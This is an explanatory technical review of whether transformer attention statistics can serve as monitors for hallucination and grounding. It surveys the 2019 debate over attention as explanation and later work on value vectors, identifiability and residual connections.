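# Can attention statistics be trusted as monitors of a model's internal state?

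## How attention works and four tests for a monitor

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each token draws on the others. An attention statistic is any number computed from those weights alone. Researchers use these statistics as monitors, meaning scores that should warn a user when an answer is probably wrong or does not rest on the document or image the user supplied.

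Attention statistics are appealing largely because reading them takes little extra compute. The model computes the weights anyway, whereas a second model that checks every answer has to run in full. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention-based monitor that adds less than 8 percent overhead to ordinary generation. Attention might also make models easier to interpret. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, suggested this, but since 2019 researchers have argued over whether the weights explain anything at all.

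An attention-based monitor needs access to a model's internals. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) compared detection methods in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. They could compute an attention score for the open model LLaMA-3 8B but not for GPT-4o-mini, because OpenAI doesn't expose its internals. This is one reason most of the evidence comes from open-weight models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, far below the strongest systems of 2026.

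### From scores to weights

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the result of each step to the token's vector. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

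Attention happens in heads, parallel units that each have their own weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 1,024 in all. In every head, learned matrices turn each hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value vector. The head multiplies the query of the current token with the key of each token it can draw on, and the product is a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. The value vector holds the information that a token passes on. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

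$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V stack the query, key and value vectors of all tokens, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger products, and dividing by the square root of d_k offsets that. Without the division, large scores could push nearly all the weight onto one token, and training would then stall because small changes to the scores would hardly change the output. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so every weight is positive and the weights add up to 1. In a model that writes text, a mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity. Softmax turns that into a weight of zero, so a token uses only information from itself and earlier tokens.

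The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The layer joins the outputs of all its heads and passes them through another learned matrix, the output matrix. An attention statistic therefore describes an intermediate quantity, before the model applies the value vectors, the output matrix and the feed-forward network.

Suppose a head can draw on three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after scaling. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, and the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention entropy measures how evenly the head spreads them:

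$$H=-\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

where each a is one attention weight. In the example the three terms are 0.27, 0.34 and 0.22, and the entropy is 0.83 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. An even split would give the maximum for three tokens, ln 3 or 1.10 nats, and a head that put everything on one token would have an entropy of zero. The maximum grows with the length of the text. For 1,000 tokens it is 6.91 nats, so an entropy of 2 describes a rather concentrated head on a long document and is impossible on a three-token one.

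Now suppose the first two tokens are source text supplied by a user and the third is a word the model has generated. The context share is the total weight on the source, which is 0.91. It measures something different from entropy. If the scores were reversed, so that the generated word had the score of 2, the entropy would still be 0.83 nats, but the context share would drop to 0.33.

A real model produces one such set of weights per head for every token it writes. For Llama-2-7B, a 250-token answer produces 256,000 sets. Anyone who wants a single score has to average them or select only some heads. The choice matters a good deal, partly because many heads put much of their weight on an attention sink, a token (often the first) that draws attention regardless of its meaning. If the sink is in the source text, the context share is high for a reason that has little to do with the content.

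### What a monitor should detect

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the supplied source. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model of about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Hallucinations can also contradict the prompt. In ten trials, the same model counted two or three Ds in the word DEEPSEEK, which has one. The two cases differ for attention monitors because the birthday question comes with no source text for the context share to measure.

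Grounding is the output's actual dependence on the supplied text or image, and it is easy to confuse with agreement with the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and cited the document because the words matched. The output is identical either way. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

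A citation that looks right is weak evidence that the model used the cited passage. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, took four consecutive words from an answer by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, appended them to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9 to 15 percent of claims on three question sets drawn from Wikipedia, and for 3 percent on a set of web passages. Removing the four words restores the original prompt exactly, so the added words must have caused the move. A measurement taken inside the model would be worth having if it were better evidence of which passages the model used.

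Some monitors compare a single statistic with a threshold. Others feed many statistics into a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal signals to predict a label such as "wrong answer". *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) warns that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. A flexible probe may also memorise its training examples. One way to check is to retrain the probe on random labels, where any accuracy must come from memorising.

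The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random failure above a random success. Say a monitor gives two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. It ranks the wrong answer higher in three of the four possible pairs, for an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold, which makes methods easy to compare. But a user can't work out from AUROC alone how many alarms will be false, because that depends on the threshold and on how often the model errs.

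### The four tests

Whether anyone should trust an attention statistic comes down to four questions.

1. Cause: does the statistic reflect what caused the output?
2. Prediction: does it rank failures above successes?
3. Transfer: does it still do so on new tasks and new models?
4. Intervention: when someone moves the statistic on purpose, does behaviour change in the expected direction, and does the statistic still predict failure afterwards?

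The test of cause is a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish a faithful explanation, which reflects how the model reached its output, from a plausible one, which convinces people. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, and that every method would fail a strict yes-or-no standard. Inspecting attention weights cannot establish whether they caused the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace how researchers moved from mapping attention to ablation, which means setting a head's output to zero and measuring how much worse the model performs. A variant substitutes the head's average output, because zeros can put the rest of the network into states that never arise in normal use. For grounding, the equivalent is to delete or alter the source and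 see whether the answer changes.

This test and the test of intervention both involve changing the model, but for different purposes. Ablation is used to find out what a head does in normal operation. The test of intervention checks whether a statistic still means the same thing after someone has deliberately raised or lowered it, perhaps hoping for better answers.

### Passing one test and failing another

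It would be convenient if a good result on one test carried over to the rest. It does not.

An attention statistic can describe something that affects a model's answers and still fail to predict its errors. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, studied three models from 2023 and 2024, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, that answer questions about images. Masking the 30 percent of image patches that drew the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so those patches mattered. Yet across 3,090 questions, correctness had almost no correlation with the entropy of attention over the image (−0.012) or the number of separate regions in focus (0.001). In a companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) conclude that attention helps a model extract features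 but does not encode uncertainty about them. That is slightly too strong. They also found that a classifier using attention data from all 32 layers of one model reached an AUROC of 0.725, so the weights held some information about correctness that the simple summaries lost.

A signal can also reveal errors without reflecting how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that claims to explain each answer by highlighting words in the input, but highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. A monitor that looked for highlighted punctuation would catch every error. That might be enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to double-check, but it would not support a claim that an answer came from a particular passage, and nobody could predict when the pattern would break.

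A statistic that predicts well in one setting may also predict poorly in another. Kang and colleagues tested a score built from the attention that each token gives itself. On LLaMA-3 8B, a 2024 model, its AUROC was 0.644 for biographies but 0.523 for trivia questions and 0.503 for mathematics problems, both close to guessing. The same statistic can also behave differently across models. Bar-Shalom and colleagues computed the lookback ratio, which compares the average attention per source token with the average per generated token, for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both from 2023. Both models have the same grid of 1,024 heads, and the ratio showed a clear pattern in each, but the correlation between heads at the same position was 0.04. For example, the ratio for head 13 of layer 30 was near its maximum in Llama and near zero in Mistral.

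Transfer between models is difficult because a head's number is an accident of training. If you swap two heads within a layer and rearrange the output matrix to match, the layer computes exactly what it did before. There is therefore no reason to expect a detector that relies on particular numbered heads to work on another model. Transfer is not hopeless, though. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed their monitor to ignore the numbering, and it beat the strongest alternative by up to 14 AUROC points on models absent from its training.

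In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) intervened on attention by adding a constant to the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks before the softmax. They expected the extra attention to help models hold on to context. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 percent, but GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did no better, LLaMA-3.2-3B seemed to do worse (on only two runs), and in OPT-1.3B gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The models are small, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Still, these results are evidence against the assumption that a model makes more use of a token when it pays more attention to it.

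Dangal and Shakya measured behaviour under the added constant but did not test whether attention still predicted errors. The three-token example shows why that needs a separate test. Adding 2 to the scores of both source tokens raises the context share from 0.91 to 0.99. A monitor that flags anything below 0.95 would flag the answer before the change and pass it afterwards, even if the answer is identical. In a single head, with everything else fixed, the constant multiplies the ratio of source weight to other weight by about 7.4 in every answer, so the ranking of answers and the AUROC stay the same and only the threshold needs to move. In a full model, the altered hidden states feed into the scores of later layers, so the ranking can change too. Training a model to raise its context share can distort the ranking further, because the share can rise on exactly those answers that make no use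 of the source.

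## The debate over attention as explanation

The debate over whether attention weights explain a model's output became prominent in 2019, and it concerned models very different from today's. Most were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a running state as they go. They were usually bidirectional LSTMs, which read the text once forwards and once backwards, so each word's hidden state carries information about the words on both sides. A single attention layer on top gave every word a weight, added up the weighted hidden states and passed the sum to an output layer, which chose a label such as "positive review". Researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each task, on about 1,400 to 3 million texts. Since each text had only one set of weights, it was natural to colour the words by weight and read the result as the reason for the label.

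### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) set two requirements for treating attention weights as an explanation of a model's prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They compared attention's ranking of words with rankings from two other measures. The gradient is the rate at which the prediction changes when a word's input changes slightly. Leave-one-out is how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they are unrelated. The rankings were only weakly related. On IMDB film reviews, tau averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. For posts about hockey or baseball,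 tau between attention and gradients averaged only 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the class. The highest average for any task was 0.47.

Jain and Wallace conceded that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, which lowers tau. But gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average, and the irrelevant words should have affected that comparison too. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, tau between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on IMDB and 0.81 on hospital records of anemia patients. They suspected that the LSTM had lowered the agreement because it mixes information between words before the attention layer assigns weights, so a high weight on one word may reflect what its neighbours contributed.

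For the second requirement, they took trained networks, shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times and recomputed the output. The prediction often barely changed, even where one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for two sets that put weight on entirely different tokens. For many texts, the search found weights close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the adversarial weights emphasised "was", but the network gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with both sets of weights.

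But moving the attention did change the prediction when a network judged from a hospital discharge summary that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in such summaries are nearly conclusive.

### Removing inputs in order of attention

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the importance of the hidden states entering the attention layer. They did not consider how the encoder produces those states from the words. Their networks sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. The final attention layer weighted sentences in some networks and all the words in the text in others. To remove a hidden state, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero and rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, so that the output layer still received a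 vector of ordinary size.

Removing the most attended sentence changed the predicted topic of 9.2 percent of Yahoo questions, compared with 1.8 percent for a random sentence, so the top weight gave some indication of which sentences affected the prediction. But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted label, even though the average text had only 4 to 16 sentences. Redundancy is probably part of the reason, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to identify the topic.

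They therefore removed items one at a time until the label changed. A good ranking puts the items that drive the decision first, so the label should change after few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a random order, a ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and a ranking by the product of weight and gradient. The attention ranking was often faster than the random order but usually slower than the gradient ranking. In all 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster than the attention ranking at least 1.6 times as often as it was slower. In ten of them, it was faster on more than half of the texts. Many decisions also stayed the same after a large share of the words had been removed, and a list of hundreds of words explains little even if its order is right.

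Serrano and Smith also trained networks with no encoder. These changed their decisions after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for simple encoders. In their review of the debate, *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) describe further support. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep the hidden states of different words distinct, and the attention weights became more faithful. Much of the early trouble therefore came from reading a weight on a hidden state as a weight on a word.

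### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) responded within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the experiments with shuffled and adversarial weights. A trained network computes its attention weights from the hidden states, and the surrounding layers learn to work with those weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this computation and chosen new weights for each text separately. Nobody had shown that a single network could produce all of those alternatives, or how much the weights vary between ordinary networks.

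Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the same kind of LSTM, using six of the two-class datasets. The networks were small enough to train in between ten minutes and two hours each, nearly always on one graphics card.

The first test checked whether the network needed attention. They trained a version in which every word always had the same weight, and compared F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the network finds. Equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 for anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 for IMDB. F1 fell by less than 0.01 on the two news and newsgroup datasets, and by 0.009 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of sentences from film reviews. Where equal weights do about as well, shuffling the weights can't reveal much. They wrote that "attention is not explanation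 if you don't need it", dropped the two news tasks and kept SST as a borderline case.

For the second test, they trained eight copies of each network that differed only in their random starting values. On SST, the copies produced similar weights. On summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely, so the very different adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found there look less remarkable. This weakens the original evidence, but it is hardly reassuring to someone who reads the weights, because several networks doing the same job would highlight different words.

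In the third test, they froze the attention weights from a trained LSTM and supplied them to a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help another model. The F1 scores were as follows.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
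| Taken from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped more than equal weights and more than any weights the simple network could learn for itself.

The last row comes from the fourth test, in which they trained an adversary as a complete network. For each text it minimised

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

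The first term is the distance between the adversary's predicted probabilities and those of the ordinary network. The second is the distance between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that distance. The adversary must use the same parameters for every text, so it has much less freedom than a separate search for each text.

Adversarial training still succeeded, to a degree that varied by task. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, not far below the ceiling of 0.69, with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model's. On diabetes, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower F1, but a divergence of 0.646 brought it down to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that most of these results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, though they say the earlier search considerably exaggerated how easy. They put more stress on the last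 row of the table, where adversarial weights were poor guides for the simple network on every task except anemia. This suggests that ordinary training finds something that the adversary loses.

That is fair, but the third test measures usefulness rather than faithfulness. The LSTM has read the whole text before it assigns a weight, so the weights can encode some of its conclusion. In principle, it could give more weight to one sort of word in positive reviews and another in negative ones. The simple network could then learn the label from that pattern, even if those words did not decide the LSTM's own output.

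### Why a second explanation does not refute the first

Jain and Wallace's argument also requires the premise that an explanation must be the only one. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this premise because they see attention as one of several possible explanations.

Suppose three hidden states contribute 2, 2 and 0 to the score for "negative review", and the attention layer gives them weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is 1.8, of which 1.6 comes through the first token. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 would also give a score of 1.8. Most of the score did come through the first token under the original weights, but the network would have reached the same answer without that emphasis. Someone who reads a coloured heat map as "negative because of this word" is usually making the stronger claim that the answer would have been different, which this example refutes.

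Such alternatives are also easy to find. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the network reduces them to a single number, so many different weightings will produce nearly the same number. Jain and Wallace anticipated the objection and accepted that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but they argued that the model should then highlight all of them.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that exclusivity is a reasonable requirement if the aim is a faithful account of how the input led to the output, and they caution anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in the attention weights. If the aim is only a plausible account, exclusivity is unnecessary, but people then have to judge the explanations, and neither paper included human judgments. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the rest of the disagreement to different assumptions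 about what counts as the same reasoning. Jain and Wallace looked for different explanations of the same decision on a single text, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter compared whole models that make the same predictions. Both approaches are weakened if a network can reach the same answer in several ways.

Settling for plausibility is risky. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. People also can't check faithfulness by inspecting the explanation, because anyone who already understood the model's reasoning would not need one. Bibal and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained networks on gender-biased data and penalised attention to words such as pronouns. The networks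 kept using those words, but the attention maps no longer showed this, and users wrongly concluded that the networks were unbiased.

### Inputs that count against the prediction

A heat map also suggests that the highlighted inputs support the answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. Their test removes the input with the largest weight and compares the model's confidence in its original answer before and after. If confidence falls, the input was supporting the answer; if it rises, say from 0.70 to 0.80, the input was suppressing the answer, which counts as a violation. They removed inputs in three ways and averaged the results, because a model may react to the oddness of a damaged input as well as to the missing information.

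The study covered nine datasets and eight architectures. In the older models, mostly LSTMs and convolutional networks with an attention layer on top, the most attended input suppressed the answer in 31 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent for an input chosen at random. The study also tested VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers from 2019 that answer questions about images and have far fewer than a billion parameters. In these, the most attended input suppressed the answer in 45 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for a random one, so attention gave almost no indication of whether an image region counted for or against the answer.

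Attention was still some guide to whether a region mattered. In the same two transformers, the rank correlation between attention and the size of an input's effect was 0.36, compared with 0 for random weights. But attention weights can't show that an input counts against the answer, because softmax makes them all positive. Liu and colleagues give the example of a restaurant review that praises the "good service" and also contains "horrible garbage". The model called the review negative, but its raw attention weights made both phrases look like support for that answer.

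Adding the missing sign helps a lot. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31 percent. Multiplying each weight by the sign of its gradient reduced this to 16 percent, and multiplying by the gradient itself reduced it to 2 percent. In the two transformers, the best method, which combines weights and gradients from all layers, still had a rate of 21 percent. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes a related method, Grad-SAM, which keeps only the positive gradients before multiplying. Using gradients requires an extra backward pass through the model, which removes part of the computational advantage that makes attention attractive for monitoring.

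The violation test checks only whether confidence rises or falls, so it counts a rise of 0.001 as much as a rise of 0.5. The transformers were also tested only on questions about images, a task on which BUTD, an older non-transformer model, had a violation rate of about 40 percent too. Some of the gap between old and new architectures may therefore come from the task. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that a high context share means the context supports the answer, since some of that weight may fall on sentences that make the answer less likely.

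### No agreed yardstick

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) see no good reason to use attention when a developer wants to know which input tokens mattered most. They recommend input saliency methods, such as those based on gradients, because these are designed to measure that. Bibal and colleagues answer that the model learns its attention weights anyway to improve performance, so it would be useful if they could also serve as explanations. This argument is stronger for a monitor that has to run on every answer than for a developer who studies a few cases.

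The other explanation methods are not a reliable benchmark for attention either. According to Bibal and colleagues, Neely and colleagues (2021) compared attention with several established explanation methods, found only slight agreement among any of them, and concluded that agreement between methods should not serve as a criterion. That conclusion undercuts Jain and Wallace's first experiment, the one part that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. The slight agreement is also in some tension with Jain and Wallace's finding that gradients and leave-one-out agree fairly well, though the two studies used different methods and models. Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argue that attention weights alone can never be a causal explanation, because nobody can isolate the attention layer's effect from that of the rest of the network. Bibal and colleagues leave open how to measure faithfulness, and they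 complain that most contributions rest on one or two tasks chosen by their authors.

### From recurrent classifiers to transformers

The claim that shuffling attention weights makes little difference holds only for some tasks, even in recurrent networks. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) first showed this. When a network classified single texts, training it with equal weights lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, and imposing equal weights after training lowered it by about four. On SNLI, where the network decides whether one sentence follows from another, training with equal weights lowered accuracy from 75.7 to 33.9 percent. On one English-to-German translation set, training with equal weights lowered the quality score from 31.3 to 20.9, and imposing them only after training lowered it to 1.9.

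Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text works like a gate, which turns each hidden state up or down based on that state alone. With two texts, the weights on one depend on the other. They conclude that attention does reflect the model's reasoning in such tasks, and Bibal and colleagues largely follow them. The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks. In their network, the second sentence reaches the output layer only through the attention weights, so equal weights hide it completely, and 33.9 percent is about what guessing would achieve with three labels. The experiment shows that the network needs its attention layer, but not that the words with the highest weights were the reason for the answer.

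Vashishth and colleagues also shuffled attention weights in two transformers: BERT, a text classifier from 2018 whose base version has about 110 million parameters, and the original 2017 translation model, which has about 65 million. Performance fell substantially on every kind of task, including classifying single texts. In a transformer, all information that moves between tokens passes through attention, so shuffling the weights in layer after layer is bound to hurt performance. This result also concerns the attention pattern as a whole, not individual weights.

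The problem of mixed hidden states carries over to transformers and is probably worse there. In an LSTM, a word's hidden state goes through one round of mixing before it reaches the attention layer, whereas Llama-2-7B mixes tokens in each of its 32 layers. Liu and colleagues added layers to their older models and found that violations became more frequent with almost every explanation method they tried. An attention weight in an upper layer of a transformer belongs to a position whose hidden state may contain information from much of the text. The weight also doesn't reflect the size of the value vector it multiplies.

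Transformers are harder to interpret because they have many sets of attention weights instead of one. The three original papers of 2019 studied a single attention layer without separate heads, and Serrano and Smith warned that multi-head attention might behave differently. Studies described by Bibal and colleagues found heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects and heads in GPT-2 that pick out parts of speech. These findings show what a head does in general but fall short of explaining why a model gave a particular answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes attention weights as often unreliable explanations of model behaviour. It suggests accounting for the different roles of heads, since some copy information from the context and some are more useful than others for detecting hallucinations.

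Removal experiments are also harder to interpret. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components do the same job, removing either one changes little, even though removing both changes a lot. In BERT, most of the 144 heads make little difference when researchers remove them one at a time, but this is weak evidence that any of those heads does nothing. Dangal and Shakya say they experimented on models that generate text partly because a chatbot writes a new token at every step, whereas a classifier chooses from a short list of labels.

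Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that an explanation need not be exclusive is still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses it to defend treating a model's attention over the sentences of a legal case as an explanation of which statutes the model predicts will apply. The paper checks this explanation by removing the most attended sentences to see whether the prediction changes. This is the right kind of check, but Serrano and Smith's results suggest adding a comparison with another ranking, because attention can do better than chance and still miss the sentences that matter most.

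### Explaining an answer and flagging an error

The debate was about the test of cause, and a statistic that fails it can still pass the test of prediction, as with the imaginary system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong. The two tests also need different information. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a test of faithfulness should not use the correct answers, because a model's mistakes have causes just as its successes do. Serrano and Smith likewise count a network as interpretable even when its answer is wrong, if it accurately explains how it reached that answer. Calculating a monitor's AUROC, however, requires knowing which answers were correct.

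The experiments of 2019 were not designed to test whether attention can be used to detect a model's errors, so neither their negative results nor Wiegreffe and Pinter's positive ones settle whether attention-based monitors work. Vashishth and colleagues came closest to a direct test, in a small experiment. They showed annotators the three most heavily weighted words in each of 100 IMDB reviews and asked whether the words were relevant to the network's prediction. The annotators said yes for 87 percent of the correct predictions and 50 percent of the wrong ones, but the network made only nine errors on these reviews, far too few to establish a pattern. In another 100 reviews with shuffled weights, the network was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the first set, so its answers depended only slightly on where the weights fell. Weights that have little effect on the answer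 but look different when it is wrong could be poor explanations and still be useful warnings.

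## What an attention weight leaves out

The 2019 experiments showed that attention weights can be a poor guide to what drives a prediction, but mostly did not explain why. Much of the reason is in the arithmetic done after the weight is computed. The value vectors, the receiving token's existing vector, the feed-forward network and later layers can each shrink, cancel or redirect what a heavily weighted token passes on.

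### The value vector

Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and another a weight of 0.2, and their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 0.40, which is five times as long even though the second token gets a quarter as much attention. If the first token is source text and the second is a word the model generated, the context share is 0.8, but the source supplies only 17 percent of the total length of the two contributions.

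Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight. They wrote a head's output as

$$y=\sum_j a_j f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

where a is the attention weight, x is a token's hidden state, W^V and b^V turn it into a value vector, and W^O is the head's part of the output matrix. A token's contribution is then the length of a·f(x). Computing it takes no extra pass through the model.

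They ran BERT-base, the 110-million-parameter model from 2018, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In a typical head, the length of f(x) varied by about 22 percent around its average, though in the most variable head it ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Vectors tended to be shorter where weights were higher, especially for the separator token in BERT's input format, which is one of the model's attention sinks. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator gets a lot of attention, but its short vectors cancel most of it. In BERT, raw weights are therefore most misleading for separators and punctuation, and are a more reasonable approximation for ordinary words.

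Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the two measures on a transformer they trained to translate German into English. They paired each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, or the longest weighted vector, and compared these pairings with ones made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 percent for weights and 25.0 percent for weighted vectors. Averaged over all layers, the error rates were much higher, at 68.5 and 60.4 percent. A vector's length also doesn't capture its direction. Two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel out, and a long vector has little effect if later layers don't use its direction.

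### Weights that the output does not determine

Like the attention layers of 2019, a transformer head can produce the same output from different weights. For example, the only source token might have a weight of 0.7 and a generated token a weight of 0.1. If their value vectors are identical, swapping the weights leaves the output unchanged but lowers the context share from 0.7 to 0.1. Identical value vectors are rare in practice because a token's hidden state also depends on its position and neighbours.

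*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that, even without duplicates, attention weights are generally not unique once the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in a value vector by more than one. The proof works by counting equations. In BERT-base, each value vector has 64 entries, so a new set of weights must satisfy 64 equations to keep the output the same, and the weights must still add up to 1. With 66 tokens there are 66 unknowns and at most 65 independent equations, so the weights can shift in at least one direction without changing the output. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough shift leaves them all positive.

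With n tokens and value vectors of d entries, a head's attention weights can change in at least n − d − 1 independent directions without changing its output. Llama-2-7B has 128 entries per head, so a 1,000-token document leaves at least 871. The number of directions doesn't determine how far the weights can shift. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, the other weights are already near zero and can't fall much further, so the alternative sets of weights may all look much like the original.

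Brunner and colleagues considered only how the head uses its weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the dimension of the key vectors also matters. For given keys, the query determines every weight, and a query in BERT-base has only 64 entries. The head therefore can't produce most of the conceivable sets of weights for a long text, possibly including many of the alternatives in the proof. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to the 2019 adversarial weights on similar grounds.

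This objection is less reassuring when attention is used as a monitor than when it is used as an explanation. Even if the model could have produced no other weights, part of the weight it did produce may have no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues remove that part mathematically and call the rest effective attention. In BERT-base, effective attention equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. Removing the part with no effect also eliminates a peak of attention to the separator in the middle layers, which fits the finding that the separator's vectors are short.

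Effective attention weights can be negative, however, so they can't be read as shares and have no ordinary entropy. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant, called efficient attention, whose weights remain a probability distribution.

### What a position stands for in later layers

The residual connection then adds the output of the attention heads to the token's previous vector. If the previous vector is much longer than the output, attention changes it only slightly, whatever the weights.

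In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured how much of a token's updated vector comes from other tokens. They included layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size. The table gives the average percentage for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a similar model from 2019.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
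|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual connection counted as half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, value vectors and the residual connection at its actual size | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |
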